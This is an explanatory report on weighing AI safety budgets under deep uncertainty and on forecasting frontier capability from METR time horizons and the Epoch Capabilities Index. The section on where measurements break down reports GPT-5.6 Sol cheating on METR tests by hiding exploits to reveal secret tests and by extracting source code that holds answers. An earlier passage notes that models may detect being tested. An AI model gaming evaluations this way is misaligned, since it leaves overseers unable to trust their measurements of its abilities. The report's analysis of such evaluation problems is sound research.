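# Valuing AI safety spending and forecasting frontier AI capability under deep uncertainty

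## The decision, and why its uncertainty is called deep

AI safety spending is money, staff time or computing power that an organisation uses to lower the chance, or the harm, of an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe might be an AI-designed virus in the hands of someone who wants to kill everybody, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Governments, philanthropic foundations and frontier laboratories each pay for some of this work. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All these funders have to set a budget now, but its value depends on how fast AI systems improve, how dangerous they become and whether the work does any good. Nobody can say when AI will reach a given level of capability, and informed people disagree by large factors about the danger and about how useful the work is.

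Economists, forecasters and policy analysts have tools for parts of this problem, such as cost-benefit analysis, trend extrapolation, expert surveys and stress-testing plans. Most of the results go into one short calculation.

### What a safety budget buys

Write *p* for the probability of a catastrophe if nobody spends the extra money, *e(s)* for the share of that probability that a budget of *s* dollars removes, and *L* for the loss, in dollars, if the catastrophe happens. The expected benefit of the budget is

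*B(s) = p × e(s) × L*

and the budget is worth having if *B(s)* is larger than *s*.

A probability distribution lists the values a quantity might take and the probability of each. The expected value is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 10%, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $10, although it never pays $10.

The US government generally uses $10 million as the value of a statistical life (the sum a society pays per expected death avoided), according to Gilson (2026), reporting on the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. At that value, the death of everyone in a country of 10 million people is a loss of $100 trillion. Suppose the probability *p* of that loss is 1% and a $5 billion programme removes 5% of it. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.05 × $100 trillion, or $50 billion, ten times the cost. If *p*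 is instead 0.1% and the programme removes 0.5% of it, the expected benefit is only $500 million, and the country has wasted most of its money. Neither pair of numbers is absurd, and no experiment available today would show which is closer to the truth.

Calculating the break-even point sometimes helps, because the country then only needs to know whether *p × e* is above or below it, rather than the exact value of either term. The $5 billion programme breaks even when *p × e* equals $5 billion divided by $100 trillion, which is 1 in 20,000. The example doesn't settle even this easier question, since the optimistic pair gives 1 in 2,000 and the pessimistic pair gives 1 in 200,000.

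### Risk, ordinary uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have long used "risk" for situations with known odds, like roulette. Under ordinary uncertainty, the odds aren't known but can be estimated. An insurer pricing fire cover, for example, can estimate the odds of a fire from records of past fires. Other insurers would accept this method, and more records would make the estimate more accurate.

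RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls uncertainty deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that describes the system, the probability distributions for its main variables, or how to value the outcomes. This definition is associated with the policy analyst Robert Lempert. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds the case where people make decisions over time in interaction with the system, so the decisions are not independent. That case fits safety budgets rather well, since this year's spending changes what next year's AI systems are like and what safety work is left to fund.

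Both how AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely this is are deeply uncertain. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. Testing the systems is of limited help because a model may detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's draft share prospectus calls this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Experts also disagree about the mechanism. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, handles this uncertainty by running his economic model with catastrophe probabilities of 75% and 25%.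 He describes these inputs as risk judgments and does not claim to have estimated them.

The effectiveness of spending may be even more uncertain, because it has been measured less. Anthropic tells investors that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear. Jones, whose spending model is covered in a later section, ran 10 million simulations with different values for the danger, its timing and the effectiveness of spending. Gilson reports that the best amount to spend was zero in about a third of them, because either the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to reduce it.

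Effectiveness is also hard to specify separately from the danger. In Gan's model, one safety programme cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a more dangerous world, or from 25% to 14% in a safer one. In the formula, *e* is 32% in the first world and 44% in the second, yet the programme does much the same thing in both. The model adds up a hazard, the chance each month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, over the whole period. If *H* is that sum, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), and Gan's figures imply that the programme removes a little under half of *H* in each world. When the hazard is very high, catastrophe remains likely even after the hazard is halved, so *e* is smaller. An analyst who fixes *e* and then varies *p* is therefore also changing how well the programme works.

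It is uncertain even whether safety spending reduces risk or increases it. Safety research and capability research are difficult to tell apart, as Gan notes, and legitimate safety work can make AI systems more capable. If this effect is large enough, some safety spending increases the danger.

Unlike *p* and *e*, the loss, *L*, is hard to settle mainly because people hold different values. Even if they agree on how many people a catastrophe would kill, they may disagree about whether a government should count foreigners, how much weight future generations deserve, and what a civilisation is worth beyond the lives of its present members. More facts won't resolve these disagreements, but a lower bound on the loss is often enough for a government to make a decision. If a programme is worth its cost when the government counts only its living residents, people who would count more lives have no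 reason to reject it on that ground. In practice, most of the difficulty therefore comes from *p* and *e*, and *L* matters most when a budget is close to breaking even.

Anyone who sets a budget acts as though *p × e* had some value, so a single donor with her own money can reasonably write down a best guess, with a wide distribution around it, and calculate. This works less well for a cabinet or a board whose members hold different models of the danger. Averaging their guesses produces a number that none of them believes, and hides the fact that the decision changes depending on whose view is used. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that under such conditions advice built on predictions can "undermine trust and hinder good decisions". His alternative, set out in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019), is to test a plan against many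 possible futures. Fist and colleagues similarly look for policies that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be small.

### How the capability trajectory enters

The capability trajectory is how the best AI performance on a stated measure changes over time. The measure might be the length of task a model can complete (its time horizon) or a composite of many benchmark scores, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trajectory doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects both *p* and *e*.

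The pace of AI development most obviously affects how much time is available for safety research. In Gan's scenario, without a slowdown, the frontier takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that scales down every later hazard, so knowledge that arrives earlier protects more of the period. A programme that needs three years to produce anything would be useless on this trajectory but could be excellent on a slower one. Anthropic has expressed a related view, quoted by The Decoder, that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) can keep up.

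In Gan's model, danger also rises with capability, because a more capable system is more likely to pursue unintended aims and is harder for people to contain. Part of the hazard accumulates each month that a system of a given capability is in use, and slower progress means more months at each level. Another part comes with each step up in capability, regardless of speed. Slowing down therefore reduces the total hazard only if what people learn in the meantime outweighs the longer exposure.

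AI may also do some of the safety work itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude model worked on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. Over 800 cumulative hours, and for about $18,000 of computing power, they recovered 97% of the performance gap on the task. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. This is a single project that Anthropic chose and reported itself, and it gave the agents a score to improve, which much safety work lacks. In Gan's scenario, AI also speeds up capability research, tenfold over the period for the same computing power, so safety work would still fall behind if AI sped it up by less.

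These effects pull in different directions. The table applies the earlier $5 billion programme and $100 trillion loss to three invented trajectories.

| Trajectory | *p* | *e* | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5% | 10% | $50 billion |
| Fast, AI little help with safety | 2% | 2% | $40 billion |
| Fast, AI a large help with safety | 2% | 8% | $160 billion |

The fast trajectory is four times as dangerous as the slow one, yet safety spending is worth slightly less there if AI gives little help and over three times as much if AI gives a lot. Even someone who forecasts the trajectory perfectly must therefore estimate how much AI will help. The table also shows why averaging each term separately is a mistake. If the three trajectories are equally likely, the average benefit is about $83 billion. Multiplying the average *p* (1.5%) by the average *e* (6.7%) gives $100 billion, which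 is too high because it ignores the negative correlation between them.

### What counts as safety spending, and how much there is

Safety spending, as defined at the start, includes research grants, salaries, computing power for safety experiments, security against the theft or escape of models, and the monitoring of deployed models. Published totals rarely cover more than one or two of these. Where the category ends is also a matter of judgment. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) applies the label to election spending, which fits only if one believes that the resulting laws would reduce the danger.

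Philanthropic grants have the best records. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grants, total about $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, a funder whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The figures are often best guesses, some money is counted twice as it passes from one funder to another, and the 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy is a half-year total doubled. Funding has still grown fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats one of around $50 million for 2020, though the definitions behind these numbers differ.

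The evidence for the laboratories is fragmentary. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but did not offer a better one, and xAI did not respond. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, which may well be true and would make a headcount unreliable.

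Computing power is perhaps the more informative measure, since laboratories ration it. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety in a sample week in July 2026. For the part of the research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. The company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability, so these figures tend to understate safety's share. Gan cites a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

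Anthropic's draft prospectus does not disclose what it spends on safety research, and the 6% gives only a rough estimate in dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If research had used all of it and the July week were typical, safety's share would be about $0.54 billion for the six months. Serving customers took some of that computing, which lowers the figure, and the treatment of shared work raises it.

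The cost of monitoring is also uncertain. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what those models use while they run under monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company has not said how much of its total computing this covers, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. Public pledges are not a reliable measure of spending either. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never delivered it.

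No reliable total exists for AI safety spending, either worldwide or at any one frontier laboratory. The best-sourced recent figure is the $1.8 billion in grants expected for 2026, which excludes spending by governments and the laboratories' own budgets. Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI capital spending in 2026 at about $1.019 trillion. Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* attributes the size of that estimate partly to the bank's assumption that nearly everything the large cloud companies invest above their 2022 level goes to AI. On these figures, safety grants equal about 18 cents for every $100 of AI investment. If total safety spending were ten times the grants figure, it would still be less than $2 per $100.

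## Measuring frontier capability and extrapolating the trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and most AI benchmarks are useful only briefly. Models score close to zero at first, improve quickly and then get nearly everything right, at which point the test can no longer distinguish between strong models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* compares GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes complex programs in one go. No benchmark has questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so no single benchmark can track capability over several years.

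Forecasters mostly get round this with METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI progress.

### METR's time horizon

METR starts by timing people on each task. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, although METR has to use an expert's estimate for some tasks. The shortest tasks take seconds. One of the longest, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, requires writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Experts took an average of 23 hours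 37 minutes to complete it.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. An agent is a model together with software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

*P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))*

Here *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

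Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the curve. The odds of success are even at the longer length and 4 to 1 at the shorter one. The lengths differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so *β* is ln 4 divided by 3.42, which is 0.405. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.405), or 0.67, which reduces them by about a third.

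Because this slope is gentle, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 33% chance of success on a 16-hour task and 22% on a 40-hour one, but 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds. Nobody has measured the seven-second figure. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Still, the estimate shows why a five-hour horizon offers little reassurance to someone who needs reliable work. Marcus likewise argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all.

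The gentle slope also makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. Near the 50% point, success falls by only about ten percentage points each time task length doubles, so a ten-point error in the measured success rate shifts the estimated horizon by about a factor of two. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited test data.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some two-hour tasks. On tasks that take people roughly 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelance contractor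 could do in two hours. An established employee might do the same work much faster.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI doesn't time anybody. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

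*score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))*

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and *σ(x)* is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 2, and both have a slope of 2. A model that scores 88% on the easy benchmark has a capability of about 1, and the formula predicts that it would score 12% on the hard one. Another model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark has a capability of 2. This puts the two models on one scale even though they were not tested on the same benchmark. The method only works if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks, because their scores determine how far apart the difficulties are.

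Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The analyst has to choose the scale's zero point and unit size, because the data don't determine them. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every slope. The published ECI uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

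To give the scores a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues related them to METR's horizons. The best fit was

*horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)*

and it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85). For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65 in their units, the equation gives three hours, where METR's original suite gave 2 hours 17 minutes. An error of a third is respectable for a quantity that has grown by a factor of hundreds. The median R² was only 0.62 when they tried to predict horizons from a single benchmark, counting the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

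A single number hides differences between models. Claude models do better than their index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on images. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, because the method counts a benchmark twice if it is split into two similar halves. Scores are least informative at the extremes, so Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which almost every model still does badly.

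### Where the measurements break down

METR's immediate problem is a shortage of long tasks. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and the best models now fail few of the tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite of early 2026 were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at a minimum of 16 hours, with a notice that measurements above that length are unreliable.

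Marcus replies that there is plenty of room left at 80% success, and he is right. If the 80% horizon stays 3.4 doublings behind the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, and both double every three and a half to four months, it will reach the 16-hour limit about a year after the 50% horizon does. METR has found very similar trends at the two levels, so the 80% figure can substitute for the 50% figure for a while.

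Cheating is harder to deal with. METR (2026) defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy to get a better score. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. For example, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

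When a model cheats on a task, an evaluator can count the run as a failure, discard it or count it as a success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these choices gave METR time-horizon estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours respectively, and METR considers none of them reliable. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by as much as a year and a half of progress at a doubling every four months. METR still concluded from its wider evaluation that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the other leading models.

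In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is about a third of a doubling, or five or six weeks of progress, so the mistake had little effect on the trend.

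Replacing the tasks may have had a larger effect. In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems with results on both suites and found that a difference of one doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one. If that ratio is right, a series that doubled every seven months on the old suite would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. The 95% interval is 1.021 to 1.390, so the true effect could be close to zero. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems with results on both suites.

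Costa's wider audit covers the public evidence up to 12 August 2026. Only seven of its 62 AI systems have both an estimate of training compute (the computing power used to train the model) and a METR horizon. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, and none of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a METR horizon. A forecast of horizons from compute therefore rests on seven data points, which are close together in time and were not sampled to represent the range of developers or model types. METR also supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative events, or 73%. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis and does not claim that they represent the whole field, so another selection would give a different percentage. But if METR's tasks or scoring have a consistent bias, little independent evidence would reveal it.

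### The objection that capability has no natural unit

Nobody has found a unit for capability comparable to metres for length. Marcus accepts that METR collected its tasks carefully, but he thinks the whole exercise is flawed because it measures difficulty by how long humans take, and people and machines find different things hard. In a later article, he doubts that Mythos, despite its 16-hour horizon, could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small, biased sample of people and that its tasks are unlike real work. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people, and few of them penalise mistakes.

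The usual reply, which Second Thoughts also gives, is that some common scale is necessary and human time is a sensible one. A one-hour task is generally harder than a one-minute task, which is enough to put very different tests on one graph. METR also reports similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differ. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

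This reply justifies the graph better than it justifies some of the conclusions people draw from it. Whether progress is "exponential" depends on the unit. Under Ho and colleagues' equation, a linear rise in the ECI is equivalent to exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither description is more correct. Another scale could make either trend curve smoothly up or down. But changing the scale does not alter the order in which models reach a given level, or remove an abrupt change of pace. If the slope suddenly doubles at some date, it also doubles there on any other scale that converts smoothly from the first. Abrupt changes are therefore better evidence of a change in the underlying progress than gradual curvature is.

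The choice of tasks matters more for a safety budget than the choice of unit, since funders care about what systems can do outside the test. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate how long a real research task AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. It is safest to treat a horizon as an index of progress on well-specified software work.

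### Fitting a straight line

METR's basic forecast takes the models that set a record on release and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

*ln h = a + b × date*

If the date is in years, the horizon multiplies by exp(*b*) each year and doubles every ln 2 / *b* years. In the original 2025 study, this exponential trend fit the data much better than a linear trend in *h* or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

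The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which period's models the analyst includes, as rounded figures for four models in Lee's article show. GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023 and GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025, which is 5.5 doublings in 29 months, or one every 5.3 months. Between o1 in December 2024, at 40 minutes, and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at 12 hours, there were 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. However, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. The doubling time for the later period is 4.8 months using the bottom of the model's interval and 2.1 months using the top.

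Proper regressions use more models but have the same sensitivity. METR's trend for 2019–2025 had a doubling time of about 207 days. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Most later estimates are near four months, including the UK AI Security Institute's 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. The table shows what each rate would mean if it continued. The last column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a 40-hour work week to a 2,000-hour work year.

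| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a work week to a work year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 3.2 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.0 years |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8 times | 1.9 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |

The three-year safety programme mentioned earlier would finish barely in time on the slowest trend and far too late on the others. The short windows are arguably more relevant because laboratories changed how they trained models in 2024, but they contain fewer models and depend more on the recent measurements that METR trusts least.

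METR published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the updated suite contains much longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 flagship, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The same models still fall short of people on work that requires judgment rather than a checkable answer.

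The ECI has been steadier. Its best score was 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 154 for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra (2026) gives that model 167. That is 17 points in 13 months, or nearly 16 a year. Mythos Preview, which seemed to break METR's graph, was not actually far off the ECI trend, as Marcus notes from an analysis by Naam. Some of the drama in METR's 2026 results may therefore come from noisy measurement at the top of its suite. Progress may be faster inside the laboratories. METR found that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

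### Choosing between curves

A straight line is only one possible shape, and with a few dozen models, several others will fit the past about as well. More flexible curves always fit at least as well as the simpler curves they contain, so an analyst needs a rule that charges for flexibility. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for a least-squares fit is

*BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n*

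where *n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of parameters and *RSS* is the sum of the squared errors. The curve with the lowest value wins. Adding a breakpoint to a straight line costs two parameters, one for the date and one for the new slope. With 15 models, the broken line has to cut the squared errors by 30% to be worth it, and with 60 models by only 13%. BIC also provides rough probabilities for combining models, a use that a later section takes up.

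BIC measures how well a curve fits existing data, with a penalty for extra parameters, but a forecaster needs to know how well the curve predicts new data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore ranks curves mainly by their forecast errors. It fits each curve to the early data, measures the error in predicting later data, then adds one observation and repeats. The main score is the error over the next six months.

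Epoch AI compared eight curves, of which the slowest was a straight line and the fastest a hyperbola. Between them were a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with an optional breakpoint chosen by BIC, a line with a logarithmic speed-up, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, a skill that laboratories began to train intensively in 2024. Because Epoch AI had taken the logarithm of METR's horizons, a straight line means that the horizons grow exponentially, and an exponential means that the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

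| Measure | Earliest data used to forecast ended in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| METR 50% horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong evidence of acceleration |
| WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning coding problems | January 2025 | No acceleration; a straight line was best |

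Across the three measures that sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. Two straight lines imply that the recent pace will continue, while a hyperbola implies runaway growth within a few years, and the data so far cannot reliably distinguish between them.

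### The breakpoint of April 2024

Ho and colleagues also fitted a line with one breakpoint to the record-setting models and estimated the breakpoint's date from the data. The best fit put it in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. Under their equation for converting capability into time horizons, these slopes correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to the slow and fast versions of METR's trend. Epoch AI later found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% at the same date, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

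On its own, the April 2024 breakpoint that Ho and colleagues found would be weak evidence of acceleration, because their method often raises false alarms. When they ran it on artificial data in which progress never changed pace, it still detected a doubling of the slope 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would therefore multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, raising a 50% probability to 72%. The actual change in April 2024 was a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2.

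METR's time horizons and the mathematics index also support an acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the same measurement artefact may affect all three. They all lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Such tasks are convenient both for tests and for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that laboratories expanded in 2024. Newer models also use more computing power to answer each question. The shared acceleration could therefore reflect a shift towards what the tests reward. The early ECI scores are also uncertain. The interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, which is more than a year of progress at the later pace, so the slope before the breakpoint is not well established.

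More frequent model releases can make progress look faster on a graph that counts releases, but Epoch AI ruled out this explanation, because its conclusions held when it interpolated the best score for every day. WeirdML, the most interesting exception, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what laboratories have been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with much confidence. The acceleration is probably real for work that a program can check. Progress on other work, including much of the research and persuasion that could make AI dangerous, is too poorly measured to show whether the acceleration extends to it.

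### The sigmoid hypothesis

Many technologies grow quickly, then slow down and level off, following an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid or logistic curve. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported such a plateau about as well as they supported continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 models that had set records in METR's data, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

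They then proposed a model with two components:

*h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)*

The base component covers pre-training and other ordinary improvements, and the reasoning component applies only to models trained to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. Total capability is the product of the components, so a new one can keep total growth looking exponential while an older one levels off. The fitted inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened, assuming no further breakthrough.

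Ge and colleagues measured fit by the average squared error in the horizon, on the same data they had used to fit the curves. The single sigmoid scored 27, the two-component sigmoid 204 and METR's exponential 340. This is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it seems, because the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the same error used in the comparison, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a small 2019 model the same weight as a large 2025 one. A version with two exponential components scored 2,875, even though setting its reasoning term close to zero would make it almost identical to METR's single exponential, so most of the difference between those two scores must come from the fitting procedure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and present plateauing as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

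Models released since have gone well past the single sigmoid, whose ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can hardly be above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data set, had already been measured at 4 hours 49 minutes before the paper appeared, although with a wide margin of error. The lower bound of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours even under the strictest treatment of cheating.

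The two-component model has done better, but its forecast still looks too low. The forecast followed METR's old trend until July 2026, and extending that trend from GPT-5 gives a time horizon of about seven hours by that date. With the reasoning component near its halfway point and the base component nearly exhausted, the ceiling would be roughly 14 hours. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a work week is nearly three times the ceiling. Estimates of such long horizons are imprecise, and only a few models have come out since the predicted slowdown. Even so, a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with a plateau that the model predicted would begin that summer.

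A supporter could say that another breakthrough arrived, which the hypothesis allows. But the hypothesis then gives no date for a plateau unless someone can predict when breakthroughs will stop. Past horizons cannot supply that date either. METR does not fit a sigmoid because, well before the inflection point, the curve is almost identical to an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Doubling the ceiling and delaying the inflection point by one doubling time, about four months at the present pace, leaves the early part of the curve unchanged, so the new curve fits the existing record just as well.

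## Looking for an AI-driven speed-up inside the laboratories

AI systems now write code and help run experiments at the companies that build them, so each system may help its makers build the next one sooner. If this effect is large, it will show up inside the frontier laboratories before it does in public benchmark scores, which cover only the models that outsiders can test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and had not released them by early November.

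Including unreleased models changes the estimated trend. The technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the company's progress at 1.7 times its earlier rate, whereas METR's figure from the previous section was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the unreleased models that METR included. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

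### The feedback loop

A small growth model shows when AI-assisted research speeds itself up. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *X* the people and computing power that a laboratory puts into research, and *R* its research output:

*R = X × A^a*

*g = k × R / A^b = k × X × A^(a − b)*

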